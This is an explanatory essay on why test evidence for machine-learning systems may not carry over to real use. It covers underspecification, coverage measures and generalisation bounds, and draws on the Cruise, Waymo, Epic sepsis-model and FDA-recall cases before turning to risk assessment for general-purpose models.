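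The researchers rigged the data, so their experiment can't show how often this happens by accident. But it does show that trained people can look at mostly correct results and miss a bad rule, and that explanations of individual predictions can help them find it.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that developers can also get unpredictable behaviour from reasonable data. They use *underspecification* to mean that the same training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores. This differs from Habli's "under-specificity" because the task here may be clear, but the data and the test don't single out one model.

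If every foot in the robot mower's training pictures casts a shadow, a model that recognises feet and a model that recognises the shadows will get the same score. On a cloudy day, the second model will miss feet that the first detects. Ordinary training does not ensure that the developers get the first model.

D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested every version on ordinary pictures, pictures with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between versions, in percentage points.

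| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 versions of ResNet-50 score almost the same on ordinary pictures, but on pixelated ones the best and worst are probably about 11 points apart, judging from the standard deviation. Scores on ordinary pictures were little help in predicting which version would do best on the damaged ones.

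Underspecification explains only the differences between versions. The much larger fall in the average, from 76 to 20 per cent, comes from distribution shift, which was severe because the researchers used the strongest damage in the benchmark.

D'Amour and colleagues' medical results are closer to practice. They made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and such a gap would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007), though only 287 pictures came from the new camera. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, the versions differed noticeably on one skin type (p = 0.03), a result they describe as exploratory.

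These models are six years old, and newer ones may vary less. But the problem doesn't depend on a particular architecture, because a test can't distinguish between models that give the same answers on it. A company that retrains its detector and gets the same score therefore can't assume that the old evidence still applies. It can, however, train several versions and keep the one that does best under difficult conditions, often with no loss of accuracy under ordinary conditions.

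### Counting active neurons

Aviation's coverage measures for ordinary code are little help in assessing a neural network. In 2017, researchers at Columbia and Lehigh universities proposed measuring *neuron coverage* instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates beyond a chosen threshold.

The toy network from the discussion of formal proofs shows a weakness in this measure. Its two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and its output is their sum. The single input x = 0.5 activates both neurons, so one test achieves 100 per cent coverage, and the output is 1. Suppose the output should be 1 for every positive x. A tester who stopped at full coverage would miss the error at x = 3, where the output is 3.

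In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage on real networks. They modified existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network so that the inputs also raised coverage. Test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer failures and contained less natural-looking pictures. The same year, Shenao Yan and colleagues found that tests designed for coverage exposed fewer faults than tests that searched directly for errors. Zhou Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger model and more detailed pictures.

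These experiments mostly used inputs altered to cause errors, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary faults, such as missing a pedestrian in fog. But anyone who cites coverage in a safety case has to show that it tracks ordinary faults, and *Science of Safe AI* still lists the lack of adequate coverage measures among the limitations of testing.

### Combinations missing from the data

Suppose fog, a low sun and a pedestrian on crutches each occur independently in one demand in 100. All three then occur together in one demand in a million. A company that recorded a million demands would have a 37 per cent chance of recording no example of the combination, despite recording about 10,000 examples of each condition.

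The ObjectNet results suggest how much the combination of object, position and setting matters. The objects are familiar and only their positions and settings are unusual, but accuracy is 50 points lower than on ordinary pictures for ResNet-50 and 34 points lower for BiT. This comparison is rough because ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with the ordinary test. On those classes alone, two versions of ResNet-50 give different labels to 25 per cent of ordinary pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures.

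Developers can estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. Suppose the shuttle's operator sorts 100,000 recorded demands by weather, light, clothing and whatever the pedestrian is carrying, and finds 40 combinations that occurred once. About 40 of the next 100,000 demands will then involve a combination that isn't in the record. The detector is allowed to miss only 5 in 100,000, so it has to recognise at least 35 of those 40 pedestrians, even if it never misses anyone else. The estimate covers only the features that the operator recorded, and the recorded demands must come from real use.

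### Why mathematical bounds are often too loose

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. EASA's example of such a bound was far too loose to be useful for a large network.

Suppose developers choose one model before seeing the data and test it on n cases. The probability that the measured error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training instead picks one of M possible models after looking at the data, and any of the M might have scored well by luck. To be safe, the bound adds up the probabilities for all of them, which gives M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this total equal to δ, the chance of error that the developers accept, gives

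ε = √[ln(M/δ) / (2n)]

For a single model and 10,000 pictures, the gap between the measured error rate and the error rate on new pictures is at most 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings. When the formula has to cover all of them, even a million pictures only limit the gap to 167 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

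The bound is this large because it has to cover the worst settings as well as the one that training finds. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how bad some settings can be by randomly replacing the labels on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. Standard networks still learned every label but did no better than chance on new pictures, so the gap was about 90 points. A bound based only on the size of the network and the number of pictures is the same for these networks as for ones trained on correct labels, so it can't be below about 90 points for either.

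Researchers have tried to improve on this by considering the weights that training actually produced. But even a perfect bound of this kind would not have protected the veterans, because it assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

### What MLEAP and the National Academies found

In May 2024, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis finished a two-year study of these problems that EASA had commissioned. Their report, *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, tests methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance by the ACAS Xu system.

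Researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No tool they tested could measure any of these factors separately, and every method needed expert interpretation. One reason is that measuring how well data represent the world requires knowing what occurs in the world and how often, which developers were hoping to learn from the data. Another is that a network may need extra examples of rare cases to learn them at all, and adding these makes the data less representative. The methods still helped to organise an assessment, at least for tables and images, but they gave no helpful results on speech data.

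Galibert and colleagues obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. They also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced data in ACAS Xu, and neither clearly improved how well the network generalised. On robustness, they found that in most cases tools can verify a network's behaviour only near particular inputs, though they can verify it across the whole domain for some networks with few input variables.

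MLEAP gives defenders of safe-by-design claims reasonable support for systems like ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers as input. For a system that detects runways in camera images, they still have to rely on expert judgement where sceptics doubt it most.

The National Academies report, which covers work up to the end of 2024, lists ten gaps in research. Four concern data and learning:

- tools for specifying and collecting data
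- public data sets for safety-critical tasks
- learning algorithms that meet a target in each scenario
- ways to detect or prevent shortcuts, such as using snow to recognise a wolf

Researchers also lack practical ways to explain predictions on a large scale and general methods for expressing and calibrating uncertainty in complex predictions. These are two of the five gaps the report lists. The other three are formal verification of larger networks, safety measures for particular tasks, and evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives, which the report describes as "largely a green field".

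To show the size of the problem, the report compares 97.0 per cent accuracy on a well-known image test with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the accuracy is per picture, while aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is per flight hour. The 97 per cent also seems to count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Even so, it is hard to dispute the report's conclusion that machine-learning methods alone can't close the gap.

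### Downer on why airliners are reliable

At the accident rate of 2022, a person who took a flight every day would travel for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks tests and calculations can't account for this safety record. If he is right, the difficulty of showing that evidence carries over to unseen situations extends well beyond machine learning.

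Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that to show a system will fail at most once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that capture whatever might matter over 10,000 hours of real operation. For a target of 100,000 hours, they have to capture events ten times as obscure. He calls this the "march of nines", after the digits in 99.999 per cent. Each extra nine makes it more likely that the tests have left out something important. Competent engineers can then have good reasons for a false belief, and Downer calls the resulting failures "rational accidents".

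*Rational Accidents* (2024) argues that aircraft manufacturers learned from decades of accidents and near misses, and kept their designs stable so that lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next. To do this, they often delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies. The book concludes that these practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people believe.

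A sceptic can easily extend Downer's argument to machine learning, which the essay doesn't discuss. Learned components have a short service history, and developers replace them often. It is also hard to say when two networks are similar enough to share a history, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture, data and test score can behave differently. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, roughly a hundredth of a billion hours, spread across many software versions.

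The argument is strongest when a system must be extremely reliable. If a fracture detector is allowed to miss one case in 1,000, the argument gives little reason to doubt a well-chosen test, since a few thousand cases can include most of what matters. It applies more strongly to the shuttle's target of one collision in 10 million hours. Downer's account of airliners also can't prove that service history is the only route to high reliability. If regulators required a long service history before first use, no new design could acquire one.

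Companies could build up experience faster by sharing it. US airlines have had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, and *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits a system that turns one operator's failure into mandatory changes for all. It urges robotaxi companies to learn collectively this way. Sharing fixes would be harder for trained networks than for a badly designed bolt, because retraining one company's detector does not improve another's. But the companies could share descriptions and recordings of the situation that caused the failure, and each could test its own system on them.

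### How defenders reply

Developers can make the assumption easier to defend by narrowing the domain. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, six features produce 1,728 combinations of conditions, but only 27 remain if the car drives only in clear, dry weather without glare. MLEAP's better results for systems with few inputs somewhat support this approach. However, the SMIRK braking system did badly with the construction worker even in a very narrow domain. Something also has to keep the system inside its domain, and if a second network checks for fog, it will make mistakes too.

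The National Academies report recommends collecting and testing data by scenario, with a separate accuracy target for each. This addresses the problem at the veterans' hospital, because a network that misses at most 0.1 per cent of fractures in every group of patients also misses at most 0.1 per cent in any mix of those groups. But it requires a lot of testing. By the 3/p rule, each scenario needs 3,000 cases without a miss, which makes 81,000 cases for 27 scenarios and about 5.2 million for 1,728. The report calls this approach promising but gives no trial results. The approach also depends on someone having listed the right scenarios.

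In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other, which they attributed mainly to the new images being slightly harder to classify. Error rates rose even though the researchers were trying to copy the original tests, so a developer has little reason to expect a system's test error rate to hold on the road.

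Recht and colleagues also found that models with better scores on the old tests did better on the new ones. A test can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better, if their scores clearly differ, even when it poorly predicts how often either will fail.

The National Academies report suggests having separate teams write their own data requirements and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students had written independently from one specification. Across a million test inputs, different programs failed on the same input far more often than they would by chance. Teams that write data requirements separately might likewise all omit the same condition, such as snow.

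The remaining reply is to have the network output its uncertainty, for example as a set of possible answers that contains the right one 99 per cent of the time. Developers set the threshold for including an answer using cases with known answers, and the guarantee holds if later cases come from the same mix. Suppose the fracture network's sets leave out the right answer for 0.8 per cent of patients without implants and 20 per cent of those with them. The sets then contain the right answer 99 per cent of the time at the university hospital, but only 97.3 per cent at the veterans' hospital, where more patients have implants.

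In D'Amour and colleagues' retina experiment, two versions of the network likewise gave equally reliable probabilities on four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed clearly on a new type. Developers can recalibrate a system in service if they soon learn the right answers. A car's sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went, but a missed fracture may not be discovered for weeks.

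### Comparing predictions with service

Most of this evidence compares one set of test data with another. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the failure rates developers predicted before release with the rates observed in use.

To study whether evidence carries over to unseen situations, developers of, say, 40 systems would each register a predicted failure rate with a 95 per cent interval and the evidence behind it. They would then leave the system unchanged while an independent group counted its failures. If the intervals were well calibrated, about two of the 40 observed rates should fall outside them. If ten did, the developers would have been too confident. Researchers could also check whether the predictions were more accurate for narrow domains, or for systems whose developers had tested each scenario separately. The study would have to include systems that companies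 withdrew early, because leaving them out would make the predictions look better than they were.

A study like this is feasible for moderate failure rates. With 2,000 fractures at the veterans' hospital, the developers of the invented network would expect about 3 misses, and the true rate would produce about 12. If the investigators agreed beforehand to reject the prediction at 8 or more misses, they would detect the error about 90 per cent of the time and wrongly reject a correct prediction about 1 per cent of the time. They would need a reliable way to find the missed fractures, such as a second reading of every X-ray by a radiologist.

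Waymo's own comparisons of this kind can't settle the matter because outsiders can't check its predictions. Even a public study would be far too small to test claims of one failure per billion hours.

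## Safety claims in service and after updates

Until someone runs such a study, the best substitute is the public record of accidents and recalls. A few cases are documented well enough to compare what a company claimed about its system with what later happened on the road or in the hospital.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In April 2023 Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, published the record of its first million miles without a human driver. It reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers would have had in similar conditions, and 73 per cent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. By autumn its cars had driven about 5 million miles.

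On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and it was designed to pull over after one. A camera on the left of the car had the woman's legs in view throughout. In Exponent's opinion, an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have stayed where they were.

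Cruise meant the pull-over as a fallback, since a taxi that stops in a traffic lane can block a fire engine. It was safe only if nobody was under the car, which the software could not reliably detect. When Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November, it estimated that a similar collision could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of even one such collision in 5 million miles was between 5 and 39 per cent, so Cruise's collision count would probably not have revealed the problem, however carefully it was done. A hazard analysis covering what the car does after hitting a person, or a single test with a dummy under the bumper, could have revealed it.

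Cruise also told regulators less than it knew. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At those meetings, staff tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also left it out. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

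The operator usually has the only complete recording of a crash, so outsiders who want to judge safety by measured outcomes depend on the operator's reports for an accurate count of crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its taxis came to break this rule. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

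Waymo approves each release against its own guidelines, so this release must have passed them. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the school bus would have found nothing wrong, so the test needed to continue until the bus folded in its stop sign.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that on the same date a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought earlier cases were likely.

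Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a formal recall for 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and wanted the cars off the road while its buses were running. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent software changes were sufficient.

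The violations continued. The district described another on 1 December, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, but that count began before the August release.

The best-documented case after the November fix had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. The fix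 stopped the car from prioritizing getting out of the bus's way, but it couldn't correct an assistant's wrong answer. Testing the assistants on recorded bus encounters might have shown how often they made this mistake.

### Did the fix work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The query is still open and is not a finding that the fix failed.

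The rate of Waymo school bus incidents may have fallen after the software fix, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the next 50 weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen from more than four to just over one. If all 60 had come before February, however, the rate would have risen. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny (2026) points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*.

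Austin's figures allow a rough check of whether the fix worked. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district's letter reported an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, the six or so weeks of term between late November and late January would have produced about nine violations, but the district's count rose by four. If nothing had improved, the chance of four or fewer would be about 1 in 18, so the fix probably helped. Violations still continued, though, and parents would have expected a fix to stop them.

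These numbers exist only because Austin had put cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reported. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, suspects there are many more cases in places whose buses have no cameras. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of how the cars behave at bus stops, because most illegal passes injure nobody.

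### The freeway closures

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had installed new software on all its driverless cars.

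In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after further incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall for closed lanes, though it had not yet finished the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. A separate recall, filed the same day, addressed cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Together the two recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

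Waymo twice changed the system in response to a closure problem and then had another one. The filings don't establish whether the November events had the same cause as the earlier ones. Either way, the claim that Waymo has fixed the fault it found is much weaker than the claim that its cars now stay out of closed lanes, which is the one that matters to a road crew.

### A sepsis warning in Michigan

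Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that uses routine data to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic told hospitals that its sepsis model had an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random scores would give 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

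At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays and missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Just 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, for whom a warning would have been most useful.

Differences between Michigan's patients and those Epic trained the model on may explain part of the gap. But when Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then a doctor may already have ordered tests or drugs, and the model's inputs include those orders. In 2024, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance using only scores from before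 the first blood culture. A high score can therefore reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, partly because hospitals are supposed to adjust the alert threshold themselves. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A hospital could have discovered the problem before switching on alerts if it had run the model silently for a few months and counted only the warnings that came before treatment.

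### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale universities looked at 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. They reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

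Most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. The FDA doesn't usually require one, because it clears most such devices as substantially equivalent to something already on sale. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices and found none for 226 of them. Only 22 had gone through a randomised trial.

The *JAMA Health Forum* study found more recalls among devices without clinical validation, but this does not show that testing on patients would have prevented them. The FDA's list includes entire scanners in which AI does one job, so some recalls have nothing to do with the learned component. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may sell far more of them, which gives faults more chances to show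 up. Comparing recalls per patient examined would help separate these explanations, but nobody publishes the number of patients.

### Why an update reopens the claim

Suppose the campus shuttle's detector has missed a child in a green coat, and the engineers retrain it. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a detector that looks at only two features, each between 0 and 1, and reports a person when this score exceeds 1:

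score = w₁ × contrast + w₂ × size

Both weights start at 1. The child has a contrast of 0.2 and a size of 0.7, so the score is 0.9 and the shuttle doesn't brake. A dustbin at dusk, with a contrast of 0.1 and a size of 0.8, also scores 0.9, and the detector correctly ignores it.

Training raises each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. Adding half of each feature value for the child to the matching weight gives w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1.35. The child now scores 1.17, so the shuttle brakes. The dustbin scores 1.19, so the shuttle also brakes for the dustbin, although the training data contained no dustbin.

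A real network has millions of weights, and engineers include the old pictures when they retrain it. This keeps its answers roughly the same for situations like those in the pictures, but nothing does so for other situations. Waymo's August release shows that trouble can also spread from one part of a system to another. The existing features for getting out of a bus's way apparently did not have this effect until Waymo changed the predictions that fed into them.

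A better total score can hide such changes. Suppose the old detector fails 100 of 10,000 recorded scenarios and the new one fails 80. The update may have corrected 60 failures and introduced 40 new ones, which researchers at Amazon call *negative flips*. If corrections and new failures were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about 6 per cent of the time, so the engineers can't be sure that the detector has improved. But they can review all 40 new failures in an afternoon and check whether most of them involve wheelchairs.

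### Regression tests and change control plans

Rerunning old scenarios after a change is called *regression testing*. It takes little effort and reliably catches the return of a known fault if the collection includes a scenario that triggers it. It is much less reliable at catching new faults. If an update makes the detector miss a kind of pedestrian that turns up once in 10,000 demands, that fault alone produces twice the failure rate the shuttle's target allows. A collection of 5,000 typical scenarios has only a 39 per cent chance of including such a pedestrian.

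For medical devices, the FDA lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance. Congress authorised these *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, which have to keep the device within its intended use
- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, the tests and pass marks for each update, and how the update will reach users
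- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Any other significant change requires one.

For example, the maker of the fracture detector might plan to retrain it every year on X-rays from new hospitals and release each version only if it passes a test on 2,000 new fractures. The maker then has to commit to the test before seeing the new version, and hospitals get improvements they might otherwise wait years for.

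But the FDA approves the method without seeing the versions it will produce, so a weakness in the test affects every update. If 1 per cent of the 2,000 fractures are in patients with metal implants, there are only 20 such cases. A version that misses 10 per cent of them instead of 5 would make one extra mistake on average, and nobody would notice. The pass mark can also drift. A rule that each version may be at most one percentage point worse than the last would allow a decline of five points over five annual updates, so the plan should compare every version with the original.

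### Keeping the safety case up to date

A developer can also tie the claims in its safety case to data collected in service. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which monitoring data update the developer's confidence in each claim and can trigger a change to the system or the argument. The new UN rules for automated driving require monitoring after sale, but deciding which claim a report undermines is harder than collecting the report.

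For the buses, the claim might be that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 of the school buses it encounters. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 5,000 a week, a fleet exactly at the limit would commit one violation every two weeks. Austin alone was recording three every two weeks, so a company with access to the bus cameras could have seen within a month or so that the claim was false.

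After finding a problem, the company has to act on it. Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to its decision to install a fix, and its cars drove about 11 million miles in that time. It restricted freeway driving while it dealt with the construction zones, but kept operating around Austin's schools. A company could state in its safety case which results would make it take cars off which roads, before anyone knows how much revenue the decision will cost.

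Monitoring also needs a record that doesn't depend on the system's own judgement. A car would not log a violation if its software classified the manoeuvre as making way for a bus. Waymo's staff found the first case, but much of the later evidence came from cameras the company didn't own. In hospitals, the final diagnosis can serve as the independent record. Wong and colleagues used it to count the patients with sepsis for whom the model raised no alert.

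### How far the cases generalise

All these systems were included because something went wrong. Nobody investigates a detector that has worked for six years, so the cases can't show what proportion of safety claims fail. Reporting exposure alongside the failures at least gives a sense of scale.

| Case | Failures | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1 person dragged | About 5 million driverless miles |
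| Waymo and school buses, before the fix | 12 citations linked to the fault | About 17 million miles |
| Waymo and freeway works, April and May 2026 | At least 13 entries | Freeway mileage unknown |
| Epic sepsis model | 1,709 missed cases | 2,552 cases in 38,455 stays |
| AI-enabled medical devices | 60 devices recalled | 950 devices, patients unknown |

The failures in the table differ greatly in frequency. The sepsis model failed at its main task two times in three, and testing it on a few hundred patients would have been enough to reveal this. Waymo's fault led to roughly one citation per 1.4 million miles. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In Austin on 12 January, six vehicles passed the same bus, five with human drivers and a Waymo that had stopped first. We can't tell whether the taxis are worse than people without counting how many stopped buses each group met.

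An incident can be evidence that a system is safe. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human driver would also have started at about 17 mph, but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

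These cases suggest that evidence gathered before release often measures something narrower than what people care about. They don't prove that such evidence is worthless, and they don't contradict Waymo's low overall injury rate. Cruise had counted collisions, but those counts were little guide to what its cars would do after one. Epic's accuracy figures were close to what Michigan found when late scores were included, but hospitals buy a warning system for early warnings. In both cases a cheap test of the relevant behavior was available before anyone got hurt, though in Cruise's case somebody would have had to think of putting a dummy under the car. More miles of the same testing would have been a slow and expensive way to find a failure as rare as the one in San Francisco.

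## Safety claims for general-purpose models

Researchers could test the sepsis model on the one task it was built for. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no fixed task. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of data, sells access to it, and learns only later, if at all, what people use it for. This makes it hard to specify the domain in which the model's risk is claimed to be acceptable.

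The harm from a general-purpose model can't be worked out from the model alone, because the same error rate can have different consequences in different uses. Suppose a model leaves an important detail out of one in every 200 documents it summarises. A book club that uses it for novels may miss a subplot. If a hospital uses it to write 100,000 discharge notes a year, 500 of them will lack an important detail. If one in 50 of those missing details is a drug allergy, ten patients a year will go home with a note that doesn't mention their allergy.

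### Khlaaf's case for a defined use

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" to evaluate without a defined operational domain because the model has too many applications. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf wrote the report for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared on a preprint server in June 2026. Her examples include GPT-3, but newer models have more uses, which makes the problem harder.

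Khlaaf also objects to the way AI researchers use the word "safety". Many of them call a model *aligned* when its goals and behaviour match what people want, and treat alignment as safety or a large part of it. She considers alignment a system requirement, which states what the system is for. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may do while carrying out that purpose. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

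A hospital might require every note to fit into 100 words. A model that omits a patient's allergy to save space has done exactly what the hospital asked. An alignment researcher could reasonably use "aligned" to mean that the model also accounts for the hospital's aim of keeping patients alive. Even then, someone has to list the ways a note can harm a patient before anyone can check whether the model avoids them.

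### Her remedy

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each application. Assessors work through five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which a fault could enter or spread, protected characteristics such as race or language, and the assets at stake. For the discharge notes, one entry might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health |
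| People | The nurse who reads the note and the patient it describes |
| Route | The model's output, through the hospital's record software |
| Protected characteristic | Language: the model may omit more from records written partly in Spanish |
| Assets | Patient data |
| Possible effect | A patient receives a drug that causes a severe allergic reaction |

They then rate how severe the harm would be and how often it is likely to occur, and combine the two ratings. They add safety measures and rate the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains. For example, if the hospital had ordinary code copy the allergy list from the patient's record into every note, the rating would fall sharply.

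Khlaaf lists 16 roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. That gives assessors 2,128 combinations to consider for one application, before they look at how a fault enters the system. Most will be irrelevant to a discharge note, and a competent team could dismiss those quickly.

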